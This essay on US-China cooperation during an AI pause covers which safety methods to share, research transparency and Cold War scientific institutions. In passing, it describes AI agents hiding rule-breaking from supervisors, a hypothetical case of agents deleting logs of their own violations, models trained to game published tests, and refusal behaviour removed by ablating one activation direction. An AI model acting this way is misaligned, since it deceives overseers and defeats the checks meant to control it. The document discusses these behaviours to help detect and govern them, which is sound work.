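No rating is worse than moderate, but the ratings are Bucknall and colleagues' judgements rather than measurements, and each covers a very broad area. For example, evaluations include both tests for biased answers and tests of whether a model can design a pathogen. They also did not compare the benefits of sharing, which a government would have to weigh against the risks.

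### Safety research that also improves AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers the second rates highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI do what people want. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. An American who had shared the method to make Chinese models safer would also have helped China build much better chatbots.

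Safety research can also speed up AI development without making any model more capable. A company may hold back a powerful model because it can't control it. If another laboratory published a solution, the company could release the model, earn money from it and train a bigger one.

But secrecy also carries risks, because an unsafe model built in China or the United States could hurt people in the other country. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues note that both countries gained from avoiding an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the systems they protect.

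A government could compare the two effects. Let *p* be the fall in the chance of an accident, *D* the damage the accident would do to the country that shares, *t* the time its rival saves and *v* the value of that time. Sharing pays if:

*p* × *D* > *t* × *v*

Suppose a method would cut the chance of a serious Chinese accident from 4% to 3%, and the accident would do 100 points of harm to the United States. Sharing the method is then worth 1 point to Washington. If sharing also saves Chinese developers two weeks, Washington should share if it values each week of its lead at 0.3 points, since it would lose 0.6 points, but not if it values each week at 0.6 points, since it would lose 1.2.

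These numbers are invented, but they show why the answer can change during a pause. A week matters more once the response window has shrunk, so a method worth sharing in the first month may not be worth sharing in the 24th. But Gan found that a pause could last longer if both countries did the same safety research, which is a reason to share early.

### A common test for dangerous behaviour

Suppose the United States and China want a common test of whether an AI agent will hide forbidden actions from its supervisors. Testers give the agent a task it can finish faster by breaking a rule, then compare the agent's report of what it did with the computer's logs. They repeat this with many tasks and count how often the agent breaks a rule and hides having done so.

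A rival that adopted the honesty test would find more faults in its own models, which is the point of sharing it. But the rival could also train a model on the published tasks until it passed, without the model becoming any more honest. Sharing test results could also reveal what an unreleased model can do.

The two governments could agree on the test's design, scoring and software, but each write its own tasks and run them at home. Each would report only whether a model had passed. Britain and Singapore already publish general software for testing models, and Bucknall and colleagues think it carries little risk of exposing secrets. The governments might later want to test each other's models, and early experiments suggest a secure computer could run the test without revealing the questions.

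Holding back the best prompting methods as well can make a test misleading. Suppose both governments agree to stop work on any model that completes a certain cyberattack in more than 20% of attempts. A model might succeed in 5% of attempts with ordinary prompts and 40% with the best American ones. Chinese testers who lacked those prompts would declare the model safe in good faith.

Governments will probably accept this gap in tests of cyberattacks. Werbach (2025) points out in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that many dangerous uses of AI also have military or intelligence value, and that neither country is likely to give them up. Tests for deception are easier to share because no government wants models deceiving its staff. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) of Tsinghua University suggest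 joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing, so there is some interest on the Chinese side.

### A method for reading a model's internal states

As a model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To build a simple lie detector, researchers record the activations while the model processes true and false statements, then look for a list of multipliers, **w**, that separates the two. They can use it to score a new list of activations, **h**:

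score = **w** · **h** = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

A high score suggests the model is processing something false. A rival using this method might catch deception that its testers couldn't see from the model's answers.

However, a method for interpreting a model can also help someone change it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models, some of them Chinese, and found in each a single activation pattern that controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. When they removed the pattern, the models largely stopped refusing. Understanding why a model makes mistakes may also help developers build a more capable one.

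Bucknall and colleagues do not rate this kind of research, which specialists call interpretability. Sharing a basic method looks like a minimal to moderate risk under their four questions. The method reveals little about power grids or weapons, but it could help improve models everywhere.

Researchers could limit the risk by demonstrating the method on open-weight models that both countries already have, such as Qwen and Llama. They would not share activations from private models or any results that made training cheaper. But a method that works on an open-weight model may fail on the private frontier models that matter most. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, lists the limited interpretability of large models among the risks both countries share, so Chinese specialists should have reason to share their own results.

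### A tool that proves how a chip was used

A rival learns almost nothing about making AI from a sensor that distinguishes training from ordinary use. The rival mainly gains a way to check the agreement, which helps both countries. It might also learn how to disguise training, but for both sides to trust the sensor, its designers have to assume that a cheat will know how it works.

Installing the sensor could reveal more than sharing its design would, such as how a chip works or how guards protect a data centre. Engineers could reduce this risk by keeping the sensor outside the chip and fixing in advance how much detail it records. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, similarly allowed only certified sensors with a set resolution.

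To guard against backdoors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying people to find flaws. Each country could also take apart a random sample of the devices its rival built, although its engineers would still have to recognise any tampering.

### A full account of a safety failure

Suppose an American company discovers that its agents have learned to delete the logs of their own rule-breaking. A full account would explain how the company trained them, what they did, how the staff noticed and what fixed the problem. Chinese developers could then avoid the same problem, and Chinese officials would be less likely to mistake a similar failure for an attack. Xiao Qian, another of the Tsinghua researchers, considers such mistakes an underappreciated danger of AI.

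This account could reveal more sensitive information than the other three examples. It might include a valuable training method, the abilities of an unreleased model, holes in the company's security, and vulnerabilities that the agents exploited in other people's computers.

Releasing it in stages would help. The company could describe the kind of training, the warning signs and the fix within a month, and disclose the vulnerabilities after their owners had repaired them. It would never need to share its code or training data. But a company can also cut an account down until it is useless, for example by saying only that an agent behaved unexpectedly and that the staff have fixed it. The account should at least give Chinese specialists enough detail to look for the same fault in their own models.

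### Drawing a line during a pause

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, officials would have to separate permitted research from banned research, and nobody could publish or teach the banned kind. Many useful safety experiments would fall near the line. For example, a team that trains 50 small models to find out which training methods make them deceptive will probably also learn which methods make them most capable. Officials who ban the study lose evidence that might help end the pause safely, but allowing it means capabilities research can continue under the label of safety research.

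A secret project could also learn where to look from a detailed list of banned topics. A vague list would reveal less, but honest researchers would not know which work was allowed.

### The case for showing everything

Plan A takes the opposite approach, called total research transparency. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* explains that anyone could read the frontier companies' code, follow their experiments and pay to run new ones in the same data centres. If people disliked something they saw, the governments could discuss it and perhaps ban it. Only model weights, some training data and a few other sensitive items would stay secret. To protect the weights, each research data centre could send out only about 1 megabyte of data a second, and everything it sent would go into a public record. At that speed, even a thief with sole use of the connection would need about 12 days to copy 1 terabyte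 of weights.

In July 2026 a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, defended this idea on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had just spent months asking AI companies about the risk of losing control of their models. Each question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they liked. For months only a small group within METR could discuss the material. A friend of the researcher compared the questioning to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, instead of asking for the blueprints.

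With full transparency, outsiders could find dangers they hadn't thought to ask about. Engineers at competing companies could see whether a developer was breaking a rule, even a vaguely worded one. The public could also check whether a company had trained a secret loyalty into an AI system that governments or armies relied on.

Transparency would also remove secret leads, at least among declared projects. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives the example of models that reason in a form people can't read. Each company now has a reason to work on such models in case its competitors do. If everyone could see the experiments, a company would know that nobody else had started, and its competitors would immediately learn anything it discovered.

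The METR researcher concedes that under full transparency, companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead. The researcher therefore predicts a weaker system in which outside auditors examine the companies, and METR is already building prototypes of one. The researcher still thinks anything short of full transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems were trustworthy.

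### Objections to full transparency

Published methods would help secret projects. The AI Futures Project compared how many new methods would leak under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who sees new methods | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at a guarded site, who can go home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave or send messages | 14% |
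| Ban on large-scale research | Nobody, because there are no new methods | Not applicable |

The authors call these very rough guesses and say they are not security experts. If the guesses are roughly right, an ordinary guarded site prevents less than a third of the leaks, so openness gives up less security than it first appears to. The much lower figure of 14% depends on scientists agreeing to live in isolation.

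The authors prefer openness because they think poor regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects. In a discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of them estimated around a 10% chance that a secret project would match top human experts undetected before 2040, and around a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then. The risk of collapse is a serious problem for transparency because published methods can't be withdrawn. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would start racing again from nearly the same position. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that know they are level take no safety precautions.

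One critic of the AI Futures Project objected that seeing a danger doesn't settle what to do about it. In Plan A, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators see no problem, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees. The critic doubted that governments would sign a deal that had no better way to settle disputes. One author replied that they would welcome a better procedure, but that improvising with good information would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a government that loses several of these arguments could decide to leave the deal.

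The AI policy specialist Séb Krier thinks that forcing companies to publish their algorithms would weaken property rights and commercial incentives. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that transparency would greatly reduce AI companies' profits. It argues that the US government can already look inside data centres if it wants to, so transparency would give the public a similar view. Krier also doubts that Beijing would let the public watch its regulators at work, which the reply does not address. The reply acknowledges that companies might stop testing for embarrassing behaviour if they had to publish the results.

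A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement, who wanted a longer halt and security clearances for AI researchers, argued that AI has advanced mainly because researchers gave their discoveries away. Google, for example, published the transformer, the design OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on. The commenter accepted that hiding research only from foreign rivals would encourage them to invest more, so the two governments would have to restrict it together.

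Which side is right depends on what the pause allows. If companies keep training frontier models under a shared ceiling, as in Plan A, openness helps everyone see what the companies are doing. If governments ban large-scale research, there are few legal discoveries to publish, and publishing an illegal one could do great harm. In both cases, governments could disclose facts such as which training runs took place and whether the models passed their tests, without publishing the companies' methods.

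### From safest to riskiest

The order below starts from the 2025 ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, splits their broad areas, and uses the same four questions to place topics they did not rate.

| Order | What to share | Who would dispute its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definitions of incidents, reporting forms and emergency procedures | People who expect governments to use standards to favour their own companies |
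| 2 | Verification tools with public designs | Dodge and Hochberg, who consider verification almost impossible |
| 3 | Tests for deception and resistance to shutdown | Developers who expect rivals to train their models to pass |
| 4 | Accounts of safety failures, without code or unrepaired vulnerabilities | Companies that fear lawsuits, and safety researchers who want more detail |
| 5 | Methods for reading internal states, shown on open-weight models | Safety researchers who would share them sooner |
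| 6 | Training methods that make models easier to control | Sheehan, who would share one that added much more safety than capability |
| 7 | Tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, with the best prompting methods | Officials who fear terrorists more than they fear the rival state |
| 8 | Code and methods for training frontier models | Planned Obsolescence and the AI Futures Project, which favour publishing nearly all of them |
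| 9 | Weights of frontier models | Companies such as Moonshot, which already publish theirs |

Some security specialists would object even to the first few items. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American frontier research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. Anyone who shares that worry might accept a common reporting form but refuse to let Chinese engineers test a sensor in a data centre.

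There is more agreement about where to begin. Xiao and colleagues propose work on risk assessment, safety testing and communication about major incidents, which covers much of the first, third and fourth items. Specialists from both countries could start on these without settling whether companies should ever publish their training methods.

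## Which institutions can keep cooperation going across a political divide?

Scientific cooperation between rivals lasts longest when no single government can end it by withholding money or permission. But scientists can rarely work on a rival's most dangerous technology without permission from both governments, so the projects that do the most for security are the easiest to stop.

| Institution | Members | Money | Secrecy | Main achievement | What broke, or nearly did |
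|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, from 1957 | Scientists attending as individuals | One industrialist, then a mix of donors | Private discussions | Contacts and ideas for arms control | The scientists broke with their patron in 1960 |
| International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), from 1972 | Scientific bodies from 12 countries | A third each from the US and the Soviet Union | No confidential research | Joint work on energy, food and pollution | The US government withdrew in 1982 |
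| US-Russian laboratory programme, from 1992 | Three weapons laboratories from each country | Mostly American | Each country kept its weapons secrets | Safer Russian nuclear materials | Both governments stopped authorising meetings in 2014 |
| CERN's work with Russia, until 2024 | CERN's member states, with Russia as an observer | Member states, plus Russian payments towards experiments | No military work, and open results | Parts and staff for the Large Hadron Collider | CERN ended its agreement with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine |

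### Pugwash and the sealed boxes

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of the organisers, recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, that they thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants agreed to keep meeting. They represented only themselves and kept journalists out, so they could say things that official delegates could not.

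Rotblat thinks it helped that about 70% of the participants were physicists who already knew each other's work. Some also had influence at home. The Soviet Academy of Sciences sent leading scientists whom Soviet officials listened to, and the American engineer Jerome Wiesner attended the 1960 conference in Moscow shortly before he became President Kennedy's science adviser.

Pugwash's best-known contribution to the test ban was the "black box", a sealed, unmanned station that would record earth tremors inside a country without the need to admit foreign inspectors. British Pugwash (2025) says that American and Soviet scientists developed the idea at a meeting in 1962, and that it influenced the treaty signed the next year. The Federation of American Scientists reported in a March 1963 newsletter that Moscow favoured the boxes as a way out of the dispute over inspections, while Washington would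 accept them only in addition to inspections. But the treaty left out underground tests, so it didn't need the boxes. Pugwash gave the negotiators a serious technical proposal to discuss, but it didn't settle their dispute.

Money caused Pugwash more trouble than secrecy did. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) describes how the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first two conferences and lent his office staff, who could process nearly 1,000 pages during one meeting. Eaton also liked to advertise his friendship with Khrushchev, and the American scientists feared for their reputations. The conference they organised without him in Austria in 1959 went worse, which Rotblat blamed on poor organisation. They returned to Eaton for the next one, then publicly broke with him in 1960.

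The Soviet government also tried to use Pugwash. In 1960 it invited the group to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow, and the leading Soviet member, Alexander Topchiev, formally passed on the invitation. Rotblat opposed accepting it because he thought the congress was propaganda, and the committee declined. Topchiev then took Rotblat aside and thanked him. Topchiev was a Communist Party member, but he knew that Pugwash would be useless to the Soviet government if the West stopped trusting it.

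### How IIASA survived the loss of American support

President Johnson proposed an East-West research institute in 1966 to improve relations with the Soviet bloc, and negotiators spent six years designing it. According to *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998), they needed political backing to start the negotiations and the promise of good research to complete them. The report of an early American trip to European capitals didn't mention the political aim.

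The most important decision was to make IIASA non-governmental. Its members were academies and similar bodies, which let East and West Germans join before their governments had recognised each other. The Soviet Union chose the chairman of the council and the United States chose the director, and the voting rules gave both blocs an effective veto. The institute settled in Laxenburg, near Vienna, because Austria was neutral and offered cheap premises. Many Western academics would have preferred London or Paris, but France would have required a treaty between governments, which the United States and West Germany refused to sign alongside East Germany.

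IIASA studied civilian problems and did no confidential research. Its first director, Howard Raiffa, never locked his office. Some members wanted to approve publications in advance, but they settled for a note on each one saying it expressed only its authors' views. Raiffa suspected that a few colleagues worked for intelligence agencies and tolerated them, since there were no secrets to steal. He also discouraged Eastern researchers who asked him about defecting, because a defection might have closed the institute.

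An accusation of spying could still do damage. In 1981 a British magazine accused IIASA's Soviet secretary of gathering intelligence on North Sea oil. He denied it but resigned immediately. The Reagan administration was already trying to cut the institute's funding, and in 1982 it withdrew all support, citing Soviet abuse of IIASA, a lack of reciprocity and martial law in Poland. The US National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the classified evidence and wanted to stay, but it gave up its membership when the White House insisted.

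American scientists then found a replacement member, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which raised $1.15 million for 1983, or 57% of the American dues. Under the founding formula, the US paid a third of the budget, so the shortfall would have been about 14% of the total. If the United States and the Soviet Union had been the only members and split the cost equally, a complete American withdrawal would have removed half the budget.

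The Soviet Union nearly left too. Officials in Moscow had decided to withdraw, but McDonald recounts that Jermen Gvishiani, who had negotiated IIASA's creation, organised party officials to lobby his new superior, who then persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. The institute therefore survived partly because of one man's connections. Britain did leave. The White House decided to return at the end of 1989, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates full government funding from 1992.

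IIASA's clearest practical success came after the Cold War, when European governments used its computer model of acid rain to negotiate a 1994 agreement on sulphur pollution. But its early caution limited what it could study. In 1974 its council rejected even a summer exercise on the law of the sea because governments were then negotiating it. An institute that avoids all disputed subjects is easier to keep open but can do less to help resolve those disputes.

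### Scientists who designed the weapons

The US-Russian laboratory programme dealt directly with nuclear weapons. It grew out of a disagreement over how to measure underground explosions, which was holding up a 1974 treaty limiting their size. In 1988 the two governments let each other's specialists measure one test in Nevada and one in Semipalatinsk. PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation* quotes an American negotiator who remembered a written agreement nearly three inches thick, much of it about the visitors' safety. Through the work, the scientists saw how much they had in common, and the Soviet side began proposing joint research.

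In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another. Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart in Sarov ran joint experiments with very strong magnetic fields for 15 years, starting in 1993. The physicist Irvin Lindemuth found that this unclassified work prepared the way for cooperation on controlling nuclear materials. Thousands of specialists eventually took part, and the United States paid for most of it. They could work on storage, guards and accident prevention without exchanging bomb designs, and participants from both countries recalled that they always knew where the boundary was.

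Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, thinks the programme helped prevent disaster. In *Epilogue*, Hecker (2023) points out that nobody stole a Russian nuclear weapon after the Soviet collapse and that very little nuclear material went missing. He may be partial because he helped found the programme, and Russian guards and other aid programmes also deserve credit. But Russia had poorly protected materials and unpaid experts, and the laboratories were well placed to help with both.

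The programme ended in stages. A warhead safety agreement in effect since 1995 lapsed in 2005 because Russia chose not to extend it. In 2013, Moscow declined to renew the main legal agreement for American aid. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, neither government would authorise meetings between weapons scientists. According to Hecker, Washington still wanted to cooperate on security but withheld approval for scientific work, while Moscow wanted the scientific work but no longer wanted Americans helping to secure its nuclear sites. Each government treated the cooperation the other wanted as a favour. The scientists remained friends, but they still needed visas and permission to talk.

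### CERN after the invasion of Ukraine

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was well protected against political disputes. Its 1953 founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results available. Its member states pay according to national income, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. CERN began working with a Soviet accelerator laboratory in 1967 and continued after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Russian institutes later helped build the Large Hadron Collider.

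After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status. That June it said it intended to let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire, and the agreement ended on 30 November 2024. This affected roughly 500 scientists at Russian institutes. Those who had moved to institutes elsewhere could continue, because the decision depended on a scientist's employer, not nationality. CERN also kept a separate agreement with an international nuclear research institute in Dubna, near Moscow, despite objections from Ukraine.

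Some researchers refused to be listed on papers alongside Russian institutes, so for about a year the collider's large experiments released papers without their usual author lists. The experiments eventually agreed to list Russian scientists without their institutes.

A neutral location and open science didn't prevent the break. One likely reason is that CERN's members had a much greater stake in this war than in the invasion of 1968. Ukraine was an associate member, and several full members feared that Russia might threaten them next. If China attacked Taiwan, an AI institute dominated by American allies would probably face similar pressure to exclude Chinese organisations. But CERN gave researchers more than two years to finish their work or move, and it distinguished between people and the governments they lived under. An AI institute could write both rules into its charter before a crisis.

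### What kept cooperation going

Funding from several countries gave the best protection against a change of government, as IIASA's history shows. Private money can fill a gap for a while, but relying on a single donor carries its own risk, as it did for Pugwash with Eaton. A neutral host helped IIASA recruit from both blocs and avoid an awkward treaty. The weapons laboratories cooperated without a neutral host because the two governments trusted the arrangement enough to let foreign scientists into closed cities.

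A narrow technical task gives people a reason to keep meeting when their leaders are angry. It also helps them show each other they are competent, since physicists can tell whether a colleague's measurement is good. The laboratories began with unclassified physics and moved on to nuclear security once they knew each other. An AI programme could start with tests on open-weight models and work up to monitoring equipment for data centres.

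Personal ties mattered in every case, but mainly when somebody with power was willing to listen. Gvishiani could save IIASA because he knew whom to lobby. Hecker and his Russian colleagues knew each other far better in 2014 than in 1992, yet they couldn't change either government's mind. By then Moscow had money and no longer thought it needed their help.

### What AI networks have produced

Americans and Chinese already discuss AI safety in several places, but few of these networks do any technical work together.

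| Network | Who takes part | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Leading scientists from China and the West | Four joint statements by July 2025 |
| Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue | American and Chinese policy experts | Three rounds of reports on AI terms |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers from universities, companies and governments | A shared list of research priorities |
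| Network of AI safety institutes | The US and mostly friendly governments, without China | Joint tests of AI models |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all UN regions | A first report |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | One two-day meeting |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and other signatories, with no Western members | A founding agreement |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety most resemble Pugwash. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who work in Montreal and Beijing, helped start them in Britain in October 2023, and later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Venice statement called for independent research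 on verification, which a pause would need.

These statements are specific enough to test, and scientists from both countries signed them. But the dialogues haven't yet produced anything as practical as the black box, such as a design the two governments could negotiate over. Some members of the dialogues have good access to officials. A working group with a year and a modest budget could build a test for one of the red lines.

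The Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue has lasted longer. Xiao and colleagues report that it began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, through two changes of American president and a long gap in official AI talks. Besides research reports, each side has published three reports explaining how it uses AI terms. These explanations are useful because the two governments have announced an incident channel without publicly defining "incident". If their officials adopt some of the definitions, the dialogue will have achieved what Pugwash did at its best.

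The Singapore Consensus came from an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American AI companies and Chinese institutions. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies areas where competitors have a common interest in sharing results. Singapore was a good host because it works closely with both the United States and China. But the document provided no funding and set no deadlines, so its main product is a list that researchers can use when they choose projects and apply for grants.

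### China's place beside the institutes

The network of national AI safety institutes does more of the practical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In an early exercise, American, British and Singaporean specialists separately tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model and compared the results. They found that small differences in method could change a model's score, which would also be a problem if American and Chinese inspectors tested models under a pause.

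China is not a member, but in February 2025 it created the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart. The association brings together existing organisations such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and relies on them for much of its technical work. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, so China has specialists who could contribute to joint testing.

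The American government has also changed what it wants from the network. Werbach writes that under Trump, this work has narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI do what people intend). The network dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025 and now stresses measurement and evaluation. This may help China take part, since its engineers could discuss how to measure a model without accepting Western views on AI policy.

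Full Chinese membership would be difficult because the institutes also handle private models and security information. But Chinese specialists could repeat the tests on open-weight models in China and compare scores with the network through Singapore. If their results differed, both sides would learn from the difference before either had to rely on the other's tests.

### The United Nations and Shanghai

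The UN's scientific panel published its first report in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Critics writing for Tech Policy Press still argued that the report failed to establish the panel's independence.

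A few days later, governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. All 193 UN members had a seat, and the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. In the consultations, governments' top priority was help with building their own AI skills and infrastructure, while most other groups ranked safety first. This matters for a pause because many countries worry more about having too little AI than too much.

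Both UN bodies give smaller countries evidence and a hearing, but neither is suited to sensitive technical work. The panel has a three-year term, and the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva, which suggests it was willing to attend but gave the talks little priority.

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. By the end of China's July 2026 conference in Shanghai, 29 countries had signed the agreement to create it. Tanner and colleagues report on a private discussion that month, where experts noted that the signatories included no Western countries and few African ones. The experts thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. They may have been more critical than a group in Shanghai would have been. The organization is also very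 new, and IIASA had little to show in its first months either.

The organisation's main strength is that the Chinese government wants it to succeed. But that government also proposed it, is hosting it and will probably have the most influence over it, which is its main weakness for this purpose. Poorer countries could still benefit if it gives them computing power and training. To help with a pause, it would need American scientists, and they would be wary of joining something that the US government saw as a tool of the Chinese government.

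### The 1979 science agreement

The United States and China have had a general agreement on science since January 1979, when President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it. It gives government agencies a legal basis for joint work and rules on matters such as intellectual property, but provides no funding. In one of its best-known projects, American and Chinese health researchers followed almost 250,000 pregnancies in China in the 1990s and showed that folic acid pills prevent serious birth defects. The results helped women in both countries and elsewhere.

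The two governments usually renewed the agreement every five years. When it was due in 2023, members of Congress complained that it helped China's military, and the governments extended it twice, by six months each time, before letting it lapse in August 2024. On 13 December 2024 they signed a new version, backdated to August and due to run until 2029. It covers only basic research between government agencies. It adds rules on researchers' safety and on sharing data, and either side can end it if the other breaks the terms.

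The new version leaves out critical and emerging technologies, including AI. An American health agency could therefore study influenza with China under the agreement, but a joint test of AI monitoring equipment would need separate permission. The agreement doesn't govern ordinary projects between universities or companies, which can continue under other laws.

The two governments probably could not have reached an agreement without narrowing it. The agreement keeps officials in contact and shows that the governments can settle terms for research during a dispute. They could use it as a model for a short agreement on AI safety that permitted a few named subjects, such as incident reports and tests for deception, and excluded everything else. Scientists would then know which subjects were permitted, as the weapons scientists did.

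### Dividing the work

Universities are best placed to develop open methods. A team from Berkeley and Tsinghua, for example, could write a test for deceptive agents, try it on open-weight models and publish the code so that other researchers could find its faults. Students who worked on it together might be advising their governments 15 years later.

Companies have the frontier models and know what has gone wrong with them. They could run the universities' test on their own models and report the results, along with real incidents. But they will worry about lawsuits and bad publicity. American aviation offers a solution. Pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons, and the regulator limits the penalties for those who report. AI companies could use a similar office in each country, and the two offices could exchange reports with trade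 secrets removed.

Governments have to permit the cooperation and protect the researchers who take part. They would grant visas, say in writing which subjects researchers may discuss, and promise not to punish them later for staying within those limits. After the China Initiative, an informal assurance from a university would not be enough for many American scientists. Chinese scientists would need the same promise from Beijing, and approval to send data abroad. Both governments should also appoint officials to read and respond to the results.

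Some specialists already work between science and government. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommend bringing more technical experts into unofficial talks with China, including staff from the US national laboratories. They work at Sandia, one of those laboratories, so they are partly recommending their own employer. The suggestion is still sensible because Sandia took part in the Russian programme and its staff are used to discussing dangerous technology without revealing secrets.

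The two countries could start with an AI version of the 1988 nuclear measurements. Each would do a small training run at home, such as one using 16 H100 chips for a week, while engineers from both countries measured it with the same sensors. The engineers would then compare their estimates of the run's size with the true figure. This would show whether the two sides could agree on a measurement, and their governments would have to work out the rules for a visit first. It wouldn't prove that the sensors worked in a huge data centre.

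### A joint laboratory

Proposals for a joint AI laboratory vary greatly in ambition. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues consider an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose making one secure international laboratory the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

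The most obvious objection to the laboratory is the need for secrecy. To study frontier models, it would need access to weights that companies guard from each other and governments guard from their rivals, and a spy would need to succeed at only one site. Ho and colleagues also worry that the laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the newest models. The consortium would avoid that problem by moving all advanced development to one place, but the United States and China would then have to trust each other with the whole technology.

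The laboratory could also come under the control of whoever supplied its equipment. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. If each contributed in proportion, the United States would provide five times as much as China, and American officials would probably expect more say. Companies could also gain too much influence, for example by lending models only for research that made them look safe.

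The US and Chinese governments could also use the joint laboratory as propaganda, citing it as proof that they were acting responsibly while they continued to race. Its scientists might avoid embarrassing results to keep both governments happy. Pugwash protected its reputation by refusing to join the Moscow congress, and IIASA did so by publishing without government approval. The laboratory would need the same freedom, including the right to report that one of its sponsors had refused to cooperate.

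A small, open laboratory would avoid many of these problems. It could study only open-weight models and publish everything. A director would hire researchers for fixed terms, as at IIASA, and the United States and China would have equal votes however much each paid. The laboratory could survive if either country left, provided each had contributed a quarter of the budget and other countries the remaining half. It could run serious experiments with 1,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices.

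In about 12 days, the same chips could also reach the training limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. The laboratory would therefore need monitoring like any other site, so it would be a good place to test monitoring equipment. American and Chinese engineers could install sensors, try to fool them and publish the results without exposing either country's military or commercial secrets.

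Singapore would be a natural location, but the November rules require an American licence to send advanced chips there. Washington could therefore block or delay the laboratory before it opened, and Beijing could stop Chinese scientists from going. Other members could keep it running through a dispute, as they did at IIASA in the 1980s, but it would do little to support a pause until the Americans and Chinese returned.
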